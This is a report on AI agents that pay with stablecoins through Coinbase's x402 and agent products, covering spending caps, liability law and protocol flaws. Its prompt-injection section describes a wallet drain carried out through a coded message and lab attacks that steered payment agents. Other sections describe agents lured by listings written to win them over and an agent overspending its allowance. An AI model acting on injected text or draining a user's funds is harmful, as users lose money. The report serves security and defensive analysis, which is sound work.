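| 10:00 | Buy 90 USDC of ETH | Placed by mistake | $180 |
| 11:00 | Buy 90 USDC of ETH | Placed by mistake | $270 |
| 12:00 | Buy 90 USDC of ETH | Refused, would bring the total to $360 | $270 |
| 12:01 | Buy 30 USDC of ETH | Placed by mistake | $300 |
| 09:02 the next day | Buy 90 USDC of ETH | Placed by mistake, because the first order no longer counts | $300 |

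The per-order limit stopped the largest error, but the agent still spent 390 USDC instead of 90. The refusal at noon included the remaining allowance, so the agent placed an order at 12:01 that fit within it. If nobody noticed, the agent would convert the entire 1,000 USDC into ETH by the fourth day.

The customer can recover some of the extra 300 USDC by selling the unwanted ETH. If ETH falls 2% before the sale, the mistake costs about $6 plus trading fees. It would cost more with a thinly traded token, which the customer might have to sell for much less than the agent paid.

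### Caps in the developer's program

With the CDP x402 SDK, the buyer's own software enforces spending limits. In mid-July, Coinbase documented caps on each payment and on total spending over a chosen period, as well as lists of approved recipients, tokens and blockchains. Its sample settings allow up to one cent per payment and five cents per 24 hours. After five one-cent purchases, the software does not sign a sixth and returns the error code `cumulative_cap`.

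A list of approved recipients restricts whom an agent can pay. If the analyst's program allows only the weather company's address, a deceived agent can't use the program to pay a stranger, but it can still buy the wrong county's file.

All of these settings are optional, and the per-payment cap is easy to get wrong. According to Coinbase's *SpendControls*, a cap set for USDC leaves payments in every other token uncapped. A cap that names no token applies the same raw number of units to every token. A cap of 10,000 units allows a payment of one cent in USDC, but 100 tokens if the token has two decimal places. A developer who wants to pay only in USDC should also make it the only approved token.

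The cumulative cap can fail because, by default, the program keeps its record of past payments in working memory, which is erased when the program stops. If a program with a $5 daily cap crashes after spending $4.80, it restarts with an empty record and can spend another $5 that day. If the company runs three copies at once, each keeps its own record, so together they can spend $15 a day.

Coinbase lets developers fix this by storing the record in a database that all the copies share. The caps still apply only to payments made through the SDK's x402 client, so a developer who has the SDK sign a payment directly has to check the amount separately. Keeping only a small sum in the wallet limits the loss from any of these mistakes.

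### When someone deceives the agent

Prompt injection is text that diverts an AI model from its user's task, often hidden in something the model reads while working. An agent that can pay is an attractive target. In May 2026, an attacker used a coded message on the social network X to take tokens from a wallet on Base that was linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

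The wallet came from Bankr, a service whose bot carries out crypto transactions, and no Coinbase product was involved. Bankr later said about 80% of the funds had been returned and the rest was in dispute. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker first expanded the agent's permissions by sending the wallet a membership token that switched on its full transfer functions. In Coinbase for Agents, only the customer can expand an agent's permissions, and no permission includes withdrawals. A deceived agent could still make bad trades within its limits.

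There is less evidence of successful attacks through ordinary web pages. Google searched a large archive of public pages and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Most were crude, and the archive leaves out most social media. Some injections target payments. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* collects examples from live sites for the security firm Forcepoint. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, one contained a complete PayPal transaction with instructions for agents that can pay. Finding such a page doesn't show that any agent followed its instructions.

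Laboratory tests show how often agents can fall for such text. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which signed records show what the user wanted, what is in the cart and how to pay. A dishonest merchant's product descriptions tried three kinds of manipulation:

| What the text tried to do | Success rate | Result of the defense |
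|---|---|---|
| Make the agent fetch another user's payment details | 90% | Blocked |
| Change the contents or price of the cart | 56% | Blocked |
| Steer the agent to a more expensive product with a false claim, such as that the cheaper one is discontinued | 73.3% | Asks the user to approve the extra spending |

These rates come from small, inexpensive Gemini models, and the last one comes from a newer version than the other two. Better models don't necessarily solve the problem, since the false claim worked at least some of the time on all 17 Google models tested. It worked only 1.2% of the time on a model from another company.

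The defense ties each request for payment details to the current user and compares the cart with the products on display. It blocked the first two attacks without rejecting any legitimate purchases. The false claim creates no mismatch between the cart and the display, because the expensive product is real and its price is correct. If the user has set a budget, the defense doesn't ask the user to confirm purchases within it, so the merchant can still steer the agent toward a more expensive product, as it can under a spending cap.

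Other studies of Google's protocol also found that a valid signature doesn't prove the purchase was what the user wanted. In the earlier *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi and colleagues (2026) manipulated an agent's choices before it signed anything. In the broader *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) listed 48 threats to the protocol and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of setup.

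*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) tested defenses for agents that trade from their own blockchain wallets. In 140 harmful scenarios, a list of approved contracts and recipients prevented 71.4% of attacks. A check that simulated each transaction before signing and compared the predicted result with a policy prevented 57.9%. It missed all 50 attacks in which something changed between the check and the actual transaction, such as a token's owner raising its transfer fee.

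Ghosh's system prevented 93.6% of the attacks and allowed 97.5% of the legitimate transactions. The wallet checks the result as a transaction runs and undoes the whole transaction if the result falls outside set bounds. Ghosh designed both the defense and the scenarios, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. In all nine failures, the attack drained the wallet slowly through 20 to 30 trades, each small enough to pass. Only the session budget limited the damage, to at most $4,760 out of $5,000. A per-order limit would also let through a series of small orders, so a customer who sets one should also set the 24-hour limit.

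### Who pays for a mistake

Coinbase puts the loss on the customer. In its December guide, it warns that agents make errors, declines to guarantee their accuracy and tells customers, "You are solely responsible for reviewing and authorizing any trades". But in June Coinbase advertised the product with the words "Set it and forget it", and a customer who takes that advice won't review each trade.

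The customer usually can't undo an agent's transaction. They can only offset an unwanted trade by making another at the current price, and they get a settled x402 payment back only if the seller returns it.

Coinbase monitors payments made through Coinbase for Agents using "know your transaction" checks, which look for signs of crime in blockchain payments. The checks could stop a payment to a sanctioned address, but an agent buying the same legitimate report twice would look normal.

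Screening may also work poorly for payments this small and frequent. Hodge (2026), writing for the blockchain monitoring vendor TRM Labs, argues in *Who's Actually Paying?* that agent payments are too small to trigger alerts based on value but numerous enough to trigger almost any alert based on count. The payments also have no human approval step at which a company could pause them, and x402 doesn't record who is responsible for them.

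### US law

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what US consumers can lose to unauthorized transfers from their accounts. Its definition of "unauthorized" is a problem for anyone using an agent because it excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave a "card, code, or other means of access" (U.S. Code). Regulation E, which implements the Act, has the same exclusion, which ends once the consumer tells the institution that the person may no longer make transfers (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). BankersOnline's *Part 1005* has the same wording under the regulation's current numbering.

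The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* interprets "access device" to include debit cards, PINs and other means of starting a transfer, which could plausibly cover an API key or an approved Coinbase connection. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a transfer counts as authorized under this law even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. The customer in the ETH example would have a second difficulty, because a transfer is unauthorized only if the consumer gets no benefit from it, and this customer received the ETH.

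But the rule refers to a "person", and software isn't obviously one. Chargeflow, which sells tools for handling payment disputes, notes that Regulation E doesn't settle whether an AI agent counts, and found no CFPB rule or guidance on the question as of November 2026. *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) warned that AI agents could greatly increase banks' liability under the Act. Prompt injection makes the question harder, because the victim could argue that the attacker started the transfer and that they never gave the attacker access.

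It is also unclear whether the Act covers crypto accounts. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Conflicting Opinions* (2023) describes two 2023 rulings from the same federal court in New York that reached different results. In *Rider v. Uphold*, the court held that cryptocurrency counts as "funds" under the Act. In *Yuille v. Uphold*, it found that the customer's account wasn't covered because it was not mainly for personal, family or household purposes. *EFTA & Crypto After Uphold* (Dilendorf, 2025) adds that the *Yuille* judge considered the account primarily an investment and so never decided whether crypto counts as funds.

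Many Coinbase for Agents customers would have no protection under the reasoning in *Yuille*, because they use their accounts to invest. A customer who uses a wallet to buy household goods would have a better claim, but the insurance analyst's wallet is for work.

In January 2025, the CFPB proposed applying the Act to crypto wallets used for purchases, including those that hold stablecoins, according to Perkins Coie's *CFPB Proposes Rule To Expand Regulation E to Crypto and Gaming Accounts* (2025). RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance site, reports that the agency withdrew the proposal that May. The GENIUS Act, signed in July 2025, regulates stablecoins, but RiskTemplate says it has no procedure for correcting payment errors and no cap on a user's liability. Alston & Bird's *Fintech Case Files* (2026) reports that a federal banking regulator proposed rules in February 2026 to implement the GENIUS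 Act's requirements for stablecoin issuers.

If the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does apply, Coinbase's disclaimer can't override it, because a company can't use a contract to increase a consumer's liability or take away their rights under the Act, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains. National Law Review's *SDNY Accepts Argument Crypto Subject to Electronic Fund Transfer Act/Regulation E* objects that a company can't meet a duty to reverse blockchain transfers. The company could still repay the customer with its own money, though it might never recover it.

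US law gives credit card holders the right to dispute a charge. According to Mondaq's article, this right covers goods that weren't delivered as agreed, even if the purchase was authorized.

### EU law

In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive caps consumers' losses from unauthorized payments and requires card issuers to refund those payments promptly. The EU's stablecoin rules, in the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, mainly cover the company that issues the token. *SoK: Stablecoins in Retail Payments* (2026) concludes that the regulation protects the asset but not the transfer. A European whose agent paid the wrong seller would therefore get little help from it. The study also finds it legally unclear whether a stablecoin payment fully discharges the buyer's debt, even when the transfer is irreversible.

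Where EU payment law does apply, the way the customer approved the agent could affect who bears a loss. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) notes that current and proposed EU rules divide liability for fraud partly according to how each company authenticates payments. If a customer logged in properly and approved the agent's access, the company could argue that it had met its obligations. The customer could argue that approving access months earlier was not consent to the disputed payment.

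## Security flaws found in x402

Most of the x402 flaws that researchers described in 2026 have one of two causes. The first is the delay before a blockchain payment becomes final. The facilitator, which connects the seller's web server to the blockchain, may tell the seller that a payment looks valid before any money has moved. The server usually responds in a fraction of a second and can't take the response back if the payment then fails. The second cause is that the buyer, seller and facilitator each keep their own record of what a payment was for and whether someone has already used it.

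Li, Wang and Wang (2026) tested x402 in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* by sending more than 25,000 payment requests through 48 test configurations. Ling and colleagues checked the x402 specification and Coinbase's SDKs against five rules for a safe payment. A third group, Wang and colleagues, tested facilitators without seeing their code.

### Five rules for a safe payment

In Ling and colleagues' formulas, r is the product, P(r) its price, v the sum paid, σ the signed authorization and n its nonce.

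| Rule | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Payment integrity | If the seller delivers, the blockchain holds a confirmed payment from this buyer to this seller | Delivered(r) ⇒ ∃Tx: Sender(Tx) = buyer and Receiver(Tx) = seller |
| Value consistency | The payment covers the price | v ≥ P(r) |
| Context binding | An authorization is valid only for the product the buyer signed it for | Verify(σ, r) ⇒ Binding(σ) = ID(r) |
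| Authorization uniqueness | One authorization pays for at most one request | Σ I(request, n) ≤ 1 |
| Execution conservation | Costly work starts only after the payment is confirmed or locked | Cost(r) > ε ⇒ Status(Tx) ∈ {confirmed, locked} |

I(request, n) is 1 if the seller serves that request using nonce n, and 0 otherwise. ε is a cost small enough to ignore.

An exact payment breaks the last rule whenever the product is expensive to make, because verification doesn't lock the buyer's money.

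### Delivery before settlement

A seller that delivers right after verification may never be paid. One possible cause is a reorganization, in which a blockchain replaces its latest blocks and payments recorded in them disappear. Li and colleagues simulated reorganizations with honest facilitators and with sellers that didn't wait for confirmation. In the worst case, 5.18% of deliveries went unpaid.

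The 5.18% figure mostly reflects the researchers' assumption that each payment had a 5% chance of disappearing. With 5,000 requests per test, chance alone could explain the difference. They also ran payments on Base's public test network to check the timing and saw no reorganizations there, so the result doesn't estimate real losses on Base.

Waiting for confirmations (later blocks added on top of the payment) removes most of this risk but slows the sale. In the simulation, the median delay between a delivery decision and a final payment was 6 seconds with three confirmations and 25 seconds with twelve. Li and colleagues suggest three confirmations for products under $1 and twelve for those above $10.

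Ordinary failures are better documented. Wang and colleagues found that 1.99% of x402 settlement transactions on Base failed between October and December 2025. In 56.2% of those failures someone had already used or cancelled the authorization, in 38.5% the wallet had too little money, and in 4.8% the authorization had expired. Ling and colleagues found a failure rate of about 0.02% in their sample. Neither rate measures how often sellers delivered a product without being paid, since a seller that waits for settlement can withhold the product if the payment fails.

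Both groups found that Coinbase's SDK for Flask, a Python tool for building web servers, could deliver a product before payment settled. Wang and colleagues found that an early version released the product after verification even if settlement later failed. Ling and colleagues found that the SDK skipped settlement when the server redirected the buyer to a file stored elsewhere, a common way to deliver large files. The eight other Coinbase adapters they checked didn't have that fault.

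Usage-based pricing gives sellers more reason to deliver before collecting payment, because they can't charge until they know the cost. Ling and colleagues tested an AI service built by the company Thirdweb, which checked the buyer's spending allowance, sent the answer and then charged for it. When 50 requests arrived together, all 50 passed the check and received answers, but the allowance covered only four of the charges. In another test, the facilitator accepted ten settlements a second, and the service collected payment for five of 50 answers.

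They blame the overspending on the upto scheme itself, because Thirdweb's version let a seller draw on one allowance repeatedly. Coinbase's version uses Permit2, whose signatures each carry a nonce, so a seller should be able to use each signature to charge the buyer only once. A buyer could still sign several authorizations against the same balance.

The simplest remedy is for the seller to finish the work but hold the answer until settlement succeeds. The seller then risks only the cost of the computing, and can remove that risk by having the buyer's money locked in escrow before starting.

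### One payment, many deliveries

The USDC contract accepts each nonce once, but it can't limit how many times a server delivers for that payment. Li and colleagues sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of one payment to a live service on Base's test network. In the worst round, the service delivered 248 times but collected only one payment of $0.001 in test money.

Ling and colleagues ran a similar test with real money, using Coinbase's facilitator and a seller they controlled. They sent 20 copies at a time in 50 rounds. In three of the rounds (6%), the seller delivered twice for one payment, never more. The two tests differ too much to compare their rates. A developer later reported that, in actual use, four of five simultaneous requests received the same proof of settlement.

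Seller software that replies before settling a payment can deliver repeatedly when it receives copies of the same payment. Li and colleagues tested an independent SDK with two modes by sending it 50 copies of one payment. It delivered 50 times when it replied first and settled in the background, but only once when it settled before replying.

To prevent this, the seller or facilitator can check that a payment is unused and mark it as in use before doing anything else. Both steps have to happen as a single operation, or two requests arriving together could both pass the check. Li and colleagues proved that this prevents repeats for as long as the record is kept. If the record is kept until after the server stops accepting the payment, the expiry check rejects any copies sent once the record is gone.

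One payment can also lead to many deliveries through a web cache, which stores copies of pages so that later visitors get them faster. A cache that stores a paid answer may give it to people who haven't paid. When Li and colleagues put a common web server with caching switched on in front of a paid service, all 1,000 unpaid requests received the paid answer. After they added an instruction not to store the answer, none did. The three SDK families they audited didn't add that instruction automatically, so sellers need to add it themselves.

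### Paying for one product and receiving another

In simplified form, a buyer in the exact scheme signs:

σ = Sign(seller, v, n, expiry)

A payment authorization has no field for the product, so one signed for a county's file from the weather company can pay for any other file at the same price. Ling and colleagues tried this kind of substitution 100 times on their own server, and it worked every time.

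x402 leaves this check to the seller's software, and none of the four Coinbase SDKs they audited did it properly. The TypeScript and Python versions checked the blockchain and payment scheme but not the product. The Java version did check the product's address, but against a copy that the signature doesn't cover and the buyer can therefore edit. The Go version left the matter to the facilitator, which doesn't know what the buyer requested.

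In June 2026, Ling and colleagues examined all 24,875 services then listed in the Bazaar. Of the 868 hosts behind them, 38% offered at least two products at the same price. Those sellers might be exposed, but the figure doesn't show how many have lost anything. The weather company, for example, would lose nothing if a buyer switched counties, because it would still receive the full price. A seller could be harmed if one of the equally priced products is sold out, restricted to certain customers or subject to a usage limit.

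Ling and colleagues propose adding a hash of the request, a short number computed from its contents, to what the buyer signs:

σ = Sign(seller, v, n, expiry, H(request))

The USDC contract accepts a fixed set of six fields, so adding another would require a different contract. You et al. avoid this by using the nonce. The buyer's software can compute it from the terms of the purchase instead of choosing it at random, and the seller can repeat the calculation. In their tests on copies of deployed contracts, substitution succeeded in all 300 trials with random nonces and in none with computed ones. The gas cost was the same. This looks like the better fix, although buyers' and sellers' software would have to use the same calculation.

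### Paid but refused

Anyone who obtains an exact authorization can submit it before the seller's facilitator does. The seller still receives the money, but the facilitator's own attempt fails because the nonce has already been used, and the seller's software may treat the purchase as unpaid. Li and colleagues reproduced this on a live test-network service, where the buyer paid 0.0001 test USDC and got a 402 reply instead of the product.

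An attacker gains no money from this, so the likely motive would be to disrupt a seller or annoy a buyer. The attacker would also need access to the request, for example through a logging system or gateway that handles the seller's traffic. Ling and colleagues note that the blockchains x402 mainly uses have no public queue of pending transactions, so an outsider can't find payments by watching one.

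You et al. sampled 26,653 USDC authorizations settled on Base between May 4 and November 16, 2026, and found that 98.7% used a route open to anyone who held the signature. They didn't observe anyone misusing this route. Among the authorizations whose expiry time they could read, the median had 296 seconds left when it settled.

To close this gap, the buyer's signature has to determine which facilitator may submit the payment. If the seller uses an ordinary wallet, that requires an extra contract to receive the money and forward it. You et al. built one that used 25% more gas than a transfer only the recipient can submit. The difference was about $0.00018 per payment, or roughly 3% of the median payment of $0.0055. The buyer's wallet also shows the contract's address as the recipient instead of the seller's. In their test with the MetaMask wallet, the approval screen didn't name the merchant.

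Sellers can reduce the harm without a new contract. If settlement fails because the nonce is already used, the seller can check the blockchain for the payment and deliver if the payment arrived and the seller hasn't already made a delivery for it.

### Listings written to win over agents

An agent can lose money if a directory leads it to a bad seller before it signs anything. Li and colleagues built a simulated directory from a public catalog of x402 services and had three AI models choose from shortlists of up to ten. They then added one service per category, with a name and description written to match likely searches. MiniMax-M2.7 chose the added service in 71.8% of its decisions, GPT-5.3 in 69.4% and Sonnet 4.5 in 68.8%.

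Adding more listings also helped the attacker. In a separate test with realistic-looking services, agents chose a single added listing 27.5% of the time, and chose one of five from the same attacker 60.2% of the time. The attack was much less effective where there was more competition. With five listings, the attacker was chosen 93.3% of the time for document services, but only 13% to 20% for cryptocurrency services, where agents had many alternatives.

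These rates don't carry over directly to the Bazaar. The simulated directory matched words and used a trust score to break ties. Coinbase also ranks services by buyers and sales, which should keep a new listing lower, but a dishonest seller could inflate those figures by buying from itself, losing only any fees. Li and colleagues also measured which service an agent chose, not whether that service was bad. They recommend checking descriptions, giving weight to reputation and preventing one provider from filling the shortlist.

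### Why no price based on the visible answer is fair

Some AI models write out reasoning that the buyer never sees but the seller has to pay for. Suppose two requests produce the same visible answer. One costs the seller 1 cent, while the other costs 9 cents because the model also produced eight times as much hidden reasoning as visible text.

A price based only on the visible answer has to be the same for both requests, even though one costs the seller 1 cent and the other costs 9 cents. At 1 cent, the seller loses 8 cents on the expensive request. At 9 cents, the buyer with the cheap request pays nine times its cost. At 3 cents, that buyer pays three times the cost, and the seller recovers a third of its cost on the expensive request.

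Ling and colleagues proved that no price of this kind can do better. Let Cmin and Cmax be the lowest and highest cost of producing the same visible answer, P the price, and Θ the largest ratio of hidden to visible text. Then:

(P / Cmin) × (Cmax / P) = Cmax / Cmin ≥ 1 + Θ

The first fraction is the honest buyer's overcharge and the second is the seller's shortfall. P cancels out of their product, so the seller can reduce one only by increasing the other. The larger of the two is at least √(1 + Θ), and it reaches that minimum when P = √(Cmin × Cmax). In the example, Θ is 8, so the minimum is √9, or 3.

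This is a problem for any pay-per-use AI service, whether or not it uses x402. A seller that can see the hidden reasoning on its own bill could charge for it under the upto scheme, though the buyer would have to trust the seller's count. The exact scheme doesn't allow this because its price is fixed, and Ling and colleagues found that nearly all the Bazaar services with variable computing costs used it, typically charging a cent.

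Researchers estimate that a hostile request could cost a seller between 35 and 3,213 times what the seller charged for it, depending on the model. The range is uncertain because they took the amount of hidden reasoning from earlier research and measured visible text on only five of the ten models.

Their defenses limit the loss but don't eliminate it. The seller caps the total length of visible and hidden text, includes expected reasoning in the price, and collects payment at intervals while sending the answer. They report no successful attacks in 500 trials and an average delay of 28 milliseconds, but their description of the workload suggests that 200 of the 500 were normal or reasoning-heavy questions rather than attacks.

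### Faults at the facilitators

Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators, which together handled 99% of the x402 transactions they observed, against eight rules. Four rules were about approving only valid payments, and four were about submitting only safe and affordable transactions. They found 49 violations, and every facilitator, including Coinbase's, had at least one. The detailed results don't name the facilitators, so readers can't tell which violations were Coinbase's.

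From these violations they identified 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities:

| Possible harm | Facilitators affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer gets products without paying | 12 | Confirmed at 2, strong signs at 10 |
| Bad requests use up the facilitator's resources and block other payments | 15 | Strong signs, not fully tested |
| An attacker makes the facilitator pay gas for unrelated work | 3 | Confirmed |
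| An attacker takes the facilitator's own assets | 1 | Confirmed without taking any |

The researchers therefore confirmed only six of the 31 directly. They did not fully test the rest, partly because doing so could have disrupted live services or taken products from real merchants.

The most common faults were basic. Fourteen facilitators would submit payments that were worthless or bound to fail, and 14 didn't repeat their checks just before settlement. Either fault can waste the facilitator's gas. Measurable losses were small. Failed settlements had cost about $5,800 in fees across Base and Solana by late December 2025.

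The asset theft flaw involved smart contract wallets that don't yet exist on the blockchain. A payment from such a wallet can include instructions for setting it up. One high-volume facilitator carried out those instructions from its own account without checking that they created a wallet, so malicious instructions could have given away the facilitator's tokens. Buyers' money wasn't exposed, because the facilitator doesn't hold it.

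Wang and colleagues advise facilitators to accept only transaction types they recognize, cap the gas they will pay and recheck every payment before submitting it. They also found that over 93% of sellers used only one facilitator each, so a fault at a large facilitator could stop sales at many businesses.

### Where the flaws originate and who loses

Who can fix a flaw depends on where it comes from. A protocol flaw affects every program that follows the specification, while an update can fix a flaw in an SDK. A deployment flaw comes from how a particular seller or facilitator set up its service. The table uses Ling and colleagues' classification where they give one.

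| Flaw | Origin | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery before settlement | Deployment, or the SDK in the Flask cases | Seller |
| Repeated use of one payment | SDK | Seller |
| Cached copies of paid content | Deployment, with no safe default in the SDKs | Seller |
| Substitution of another product | Protocol | Seller, if the products have different rules |
| Submission by a stranger | Protocol | Buyer |
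| Misleading directory listings | Directory | Buyer and competing sellers |
| Prices that ignore hidden reasoning | Deployment | Seller, or honest buyers if the price is high |
| Unsafe or worthless transactions | Deployment | Facilitator |

Sellers bear most of these losses, whereas the normal risk in x402 is that a buyer pays and receives nothing. The amount per sale is usually tiny, but software can repeat an attack thousands of times.

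When a specification recommends a safeguard without requiring it, it is harder to tell whether a flaw lies in the protocol or in its deployment. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from x402's rules for the Cardano blockchain, which warn that a recent payment can disappear but only recommend waiting for confirmation. The researchers used Tamarin, a program that either proves that a stated property holds or finds a sequence of events that violates it. It found a sequence in which the seller delivers and the payment then disappears. Once the researchers made confirmation mandatory in the model, Tamarin proved that this couldn't happen and that normal sales still worked.

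Jiang and colleagues found 40 previously undocumented problems across x402 and three competing protocols. In September 2026 they were still withholding some details because developers hadn't finished investigating or fixing several of the problems.

### What Coinbase changed

In November 2025, Ling and colleagues told Coinbase about all their findings except the pricing limit, which isn't a fault in Coinbase's software. Wang and colleagues contacted 14 of the 15 facilitators they studied in January 2026. By February 6, three facilitators (Coinbase, PayAI and Mogami) had confirmed a total of six vulnerabilities and fixed some. Wang and colleagues say Coinbase made changes but don't list them. Li and colleagues sent Coinbase three reports, about Permit2 settlement, registration in the Bazaar and the missing link between payment and product, but their study doesn't include Coinbase's response.

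Ling and colleagues identify two related repairs in public code. In February 2026, Coinbase fixed a bug in its SDK that could produce invalid signatures when a program signed several payments at once. In March, the x402 project added a temporary record of Solana payments in progress, which helps prevent a payment from being used twice within 120 seconds. Ling and colleagues call this a partial fix and propose an equivalent for Base.

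Cantina confirmed a fix for upto that lets only a named facilitator submit the payment, but Li and colleagues found in May that the Permit2 contract for exact payments still had no such restriction. Ordinary USDC payments on Base also had no such restriction. You and colleagues collected a sample of payments up to mid-November. Coinbase's facilitator submitted 92.5% of the payments they traced to x402, and none of those payments used the version that only the recipient can submit. The sample can't show whether buyers' software had started to compute nonces from purchase terms.

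### Which flaws could affect a Coinbase Business checkout

The three main studies tested other payment schemes, so their rates don't apply to checkouts. The following is reasoning from the design.

A merchant avoids the losses from early delivery by waiting for the COMPLETED status instead of relying on the agent's 200 reply.

Reuse of a payment is less likely because each checkout accepts only one payment. But repeated delivery and substitution remain possible if the merchant copied the August sample code without adding its own delivery records. Coinbase also doesn't control web caches, so the merchant has to prevent them from storing paid files.

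A stranger probably can't submit the payment first if checkouts follow the Commerce Payments Protocol, in which the buyer's signature names the operator. You et al. tested that protocol's deployed contracts with nine kinds of attack, including substitution and submission by a stranger, and none succeeded. They tested only an immediate charge, not a separate hold and capture. The protection costs about $0.00138 in gas per payment, compared with $0.00072 for an exact payment.

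The flaw that exposed one facilitator's assets also looks unlikely here. It depended on wallets that didn't yet exist on the blockchain, and in August Coinbase required buyers with smart-contract wallets to set them up before paying a checkout. Hidden reasoning remains a problem for a merchant selling AI answers, because a checkout fixes the price before the model starts work.

The buyer's main risk is still that a merchant takes the money and sends nothing. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) points out that the exact, upto and batch-settlement schemes have no hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver. The Commerce Payments Protocol has such a hold, but it does little to protect a checkout buyer because Coinbase captures the money without waiting for delivery.

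## What Coinbase gains and what competing payment systems offer

Coinbase can earn money from an agent's purchase through the token, the blockchain, the facilitator, the merchant's account and the exchange. On Coinbase's *Second Quarter 2026 Analyst Call* (2026), held on July 30, chief financial officer Alesia Haas said that agents' transactions bring in revenue the same way people's do. She gave no forecast for agents and said it was "very early days".

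### How Coinbase earns from an agent's payment

Circle earns interest on the reserves it holds to back USDC, and Coinbase gets part of that income under a contract between the two companies. In its filing for the second quarter of 2026, Coinbase (2026) reported $292.1 million in stablecoin revenue. It spent $119.1 million on rewards for customers who hold USDC, about 41 cents per dollar of that revenue. In the third quarter, stablecoin revenue was $328 million, according to The Block's *Coinbase Q3 net income jumps 66% as prediction markets gain traction* (2026). That figure includes $21 million from Coinbase's own USDC, which the second-quarter figure leaves out. Without it, stablecoin revenue rose from $292 million to $307 million.

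This income depends on how much USDC people hold, and on interest rates, but not on how often the USDC changes hands. Circle (2026) reported an average of $73.3 billion in circulation in the third quarter. If all of Coinbase's $328 million came from USDC, it earned about 1.8 cents a year on each dollar of USDC in existence:

$328 million × 4 ÷ $73.3 billion ≈ 1.8%

A million agents with $20 each would hold $20 million of USDC, which at that rate would bring Coinbase about $360,000 a year before rewards. That income would be new only if the agents' owners did not already hold the USDC. When an agent pays a seller one cent, the cent moves to another wallet and the total amount of USDC stays the same. Coinbase therefore gains more from agents and merchants that keep large balances than from agents that make many tiny payments.

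Coinbase earns a fee on every Base transaction. Haas said the fee was under a cent and that the total was not yet material, so Coinbase includes it in "other transaction revenue", which came to $47.4 million in the second quarter. At the gas cost that You et al. measured for an exact payment, a million payments would generate about $720. When Coinbase's own facilitator submits the payment, Coinbase also pays that gas, so only the seller's fee brings in new money.

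That fee is $0.001 per on-chain transaction after the free allowance. Visa counted 109.6 million x402 transactions between May 2025 and April 21, 2026, after removing test activity and wash trades (payments that people make to themselves to inflate the figures). If Coinbase had charged for all of them, it would have collected about $110,000, compared with total revenue of $1.22 billion in the third quarter alone. This may be why Haas told analysts that Coinbase had no revenue source specific to its agent products, although the facilitator had charged fees since January.

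Coinbase can earn more per sale from a checkout than from an exact payment. At the 1% fee that FinCobra reported for some merchants, Coinbase would collect 50 cents on a $50 purchase, as much as from 500 exact payments. Coinbase can also earn reserve income while the merchant leaves the USDC in its account.

Trading is probably the quickest way for agents to add to Coinbase's revenue. Consumer trading brought in $451.7 million in the second quarter, 31% less than a year earlier, so Coinbase has a strong reason to increase it. If a customer paid a 0.5% fee, a $100 trade would earn Coinbase 50 cents, whether the trade made or lost money. An agent that trades too often would therefore add to Coinbase's revenue at the customer's expense, which is one more reason for customers to set the optional spending limits.

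### A one-cent and a $50 purchase

Stripe, which processes online payments, has long charged a standard US price of 2.9% plus 30 cents for an online card payment. The table applies that price to the one-cent market report, a $1 file and the $50 rain gauge. The x402 fees are for a seller that has used up its free transactions, and the checkout fees are calculated at the reported 1%, without rounding.

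| Price | Card fee | x402 exact through Coinbase's facilitator | Coinbase Business checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $0.3003 (3,003%) | $0.001 (10%) | $0.0001 (1%) |
| $1 | $0.329 (33%) | $0.001 (0.1%) | $0.01 (1%) |
| $50 | $1.75 (3.5%) | $0.001 (0.002%) | $0.50 (1%) |

If the buyer paid by card, the seller of the one-cent report would lose 29 cents on the sale. Nearly all of that loss comes from the fixed 30-cent charge, so removing the percentage charge would hardly help. Even a special rate with a fixed charge of five cents would cost the seller five times the price of the report.

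Visa, which has an interest in defending cards, agrees that fixed fees make them unsuitable for payments this small. It puts the average payment on x402 and on a rival protocol at a fraction of a cent, but its own totals imply averages of about 14 cents and 22 cents. Cards would still be unsuitable at those averages, since the card fee on a 14-cent sale would be more than double the price.

The shop saves $1.25 on the rain gauge by using a checkout instead of a card. That is still worth having, but converting dollars to USDC and back could use up part of it, and the table leaves out that cost. The buyer gives up the right to dispute the charge, and so has little reason to agree unless the shop lowers the price.

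Sellers can also accept cards for tiny purchases by combining the purchases into one charge. In the Cloudflare test that Allen and colleagues describe, the operator of a web crawler pays one total at the end of each day. If the crawler reads 5,000 pages at a cent each, the card fee on a single $50 charge is $1.75. Under x402's exact scheme, 5,000 separate payments would cost $5 in facilitator fees. Batch-settlement would cost less than a cent if the buyer deposited the $50 at once and the seller collected it at the end.

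A buyer and seller who deal with each other every day can open an account and settle up later, as businesses did long before blockchains. The card's problem with small payments is therefore worst when an agent buys once from a seller it has never dealt with.

### The case for stablecoins and the case for cards

Coinbase and Circle argue for stablecoins. Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said in the *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings AMA Call* (2026) that AI agents were already creating wallets on Coinbase's systems, and that Base settles payments in under a second for less than a cent. Gagan Mac of Circle makes a similar argument about cost and speed. A program can create a wallet without a bank checking anyone's identity, and can use it at any hour.

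These advantages are real but limited. The agent can't spend from the wallet until someone puts money in it, and that person has usually passed an identity check at an exchange such as Coinbase. Cards also work at night and on weekends, though the merchant may wait days for the money. That delay matters to a business short of cash but doesn't affect the agent.

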